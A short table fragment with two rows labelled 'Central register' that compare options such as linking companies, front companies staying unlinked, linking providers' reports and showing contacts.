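| Central register | Yes | Yes, including linked companies | Yes, with the developer's explanation | Can link providers' reports | Shows whom to contact |
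| Central register | No | Partly; front companies may stay unlinked | Upper limit for linked accounts | Can link providers' reports | Shows known providers only |
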